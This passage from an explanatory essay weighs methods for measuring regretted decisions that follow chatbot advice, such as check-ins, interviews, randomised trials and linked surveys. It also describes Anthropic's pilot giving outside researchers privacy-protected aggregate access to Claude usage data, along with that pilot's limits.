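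Random selection shows how much regret the question brings out, but not whether the question also creates some. Check-ins are also more intrusive than a voluntary survey. Someone who asked for help with one message may not want a company's product to bring up their divorce a week later, and their answer would become another sensitive record. Asking permission when giving the advice would reduce this problem but exclude some of the people who are least likely to speak up.

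Interviewers can explore whether a person would have made the same decision anyway. Anthropic's rules for interviews completed since 23 March 2026 already allow it to combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use, and to analyse several interviews with the same person together. But aggregated summaries wouldn't show whether a particular person with a regret had left a marker, so the linked survey would need more specific consent. It would also be wise to have people conduct some of the interviews, since users may not want to criticise Claude to another version of Claude.

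Randomised trials require the least access to private conversations, because nobody would have to read a log. A company could randomly give some consenting users a version of the chatbot that asks what they want to say before it drafts a personal message, then survey all the participants about their decisions. The trial would estimate how many regretted decisions the change prevented, which may matter more to users than the total number. But it would not show how many harms remained in both groups, and it would need to be very large if the harm is rare.

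### What outside researchers have been able to study

Companies have an interest in the results of such studies, and outsiders can rarely check them. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on company reports about chatbot use: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that gathers and analyses real AI conversations. Such a platform allows independent research, but it doesn't give researchers access to companies' full traffic or a way to contact users.

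Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude usage data. Groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied about 250,000 from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The groups were free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked, and Anthropic released the aggregate data.

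Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation and received only categories, descriptions and counts, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying text. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Fiedler found the same danger in using error rates from another setting.

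Anthropic also warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing is wrong. The descriptions of the resulting groups also tend to emphasise the most worrying cases. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to measure how common a harm is with fixed-answer questions rather than with these groups.

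The privacy protections also make rare harms hard to study. Anthropic removes any group with too few users or conversations, and plans to raise the minimum substantially. At the published rate, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain only about 45 with actualized action distortion. If researchers divided those by topic or by how attached the users were, many of the groups could fall below the minimum.

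Specialists at Imperial College London tested these protections for two weeks and could not identify users from the released data. But each study used a separate random sample, and Anthropic says it would reassess the risks if it supported research that followed users over time. The test is therefore weak evidence about how safe a linked survey would be.

A linked survey could divide the information between the company and an outside team. The company would run the marker check on the conversations of people who had consented, then give the outside team only a random code for each person and a yes or no for whether the check found markers. The outside team would ask people about regrets and would not share their answers with the company. Without reading any chats, it could then calculate that four of 60 people had left markers.

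Someone would still have to read the conversations to find out whether those four markers were real. Users can consent to this for themselves, but not for the partners, relatives and colleagues whose private lives they described.
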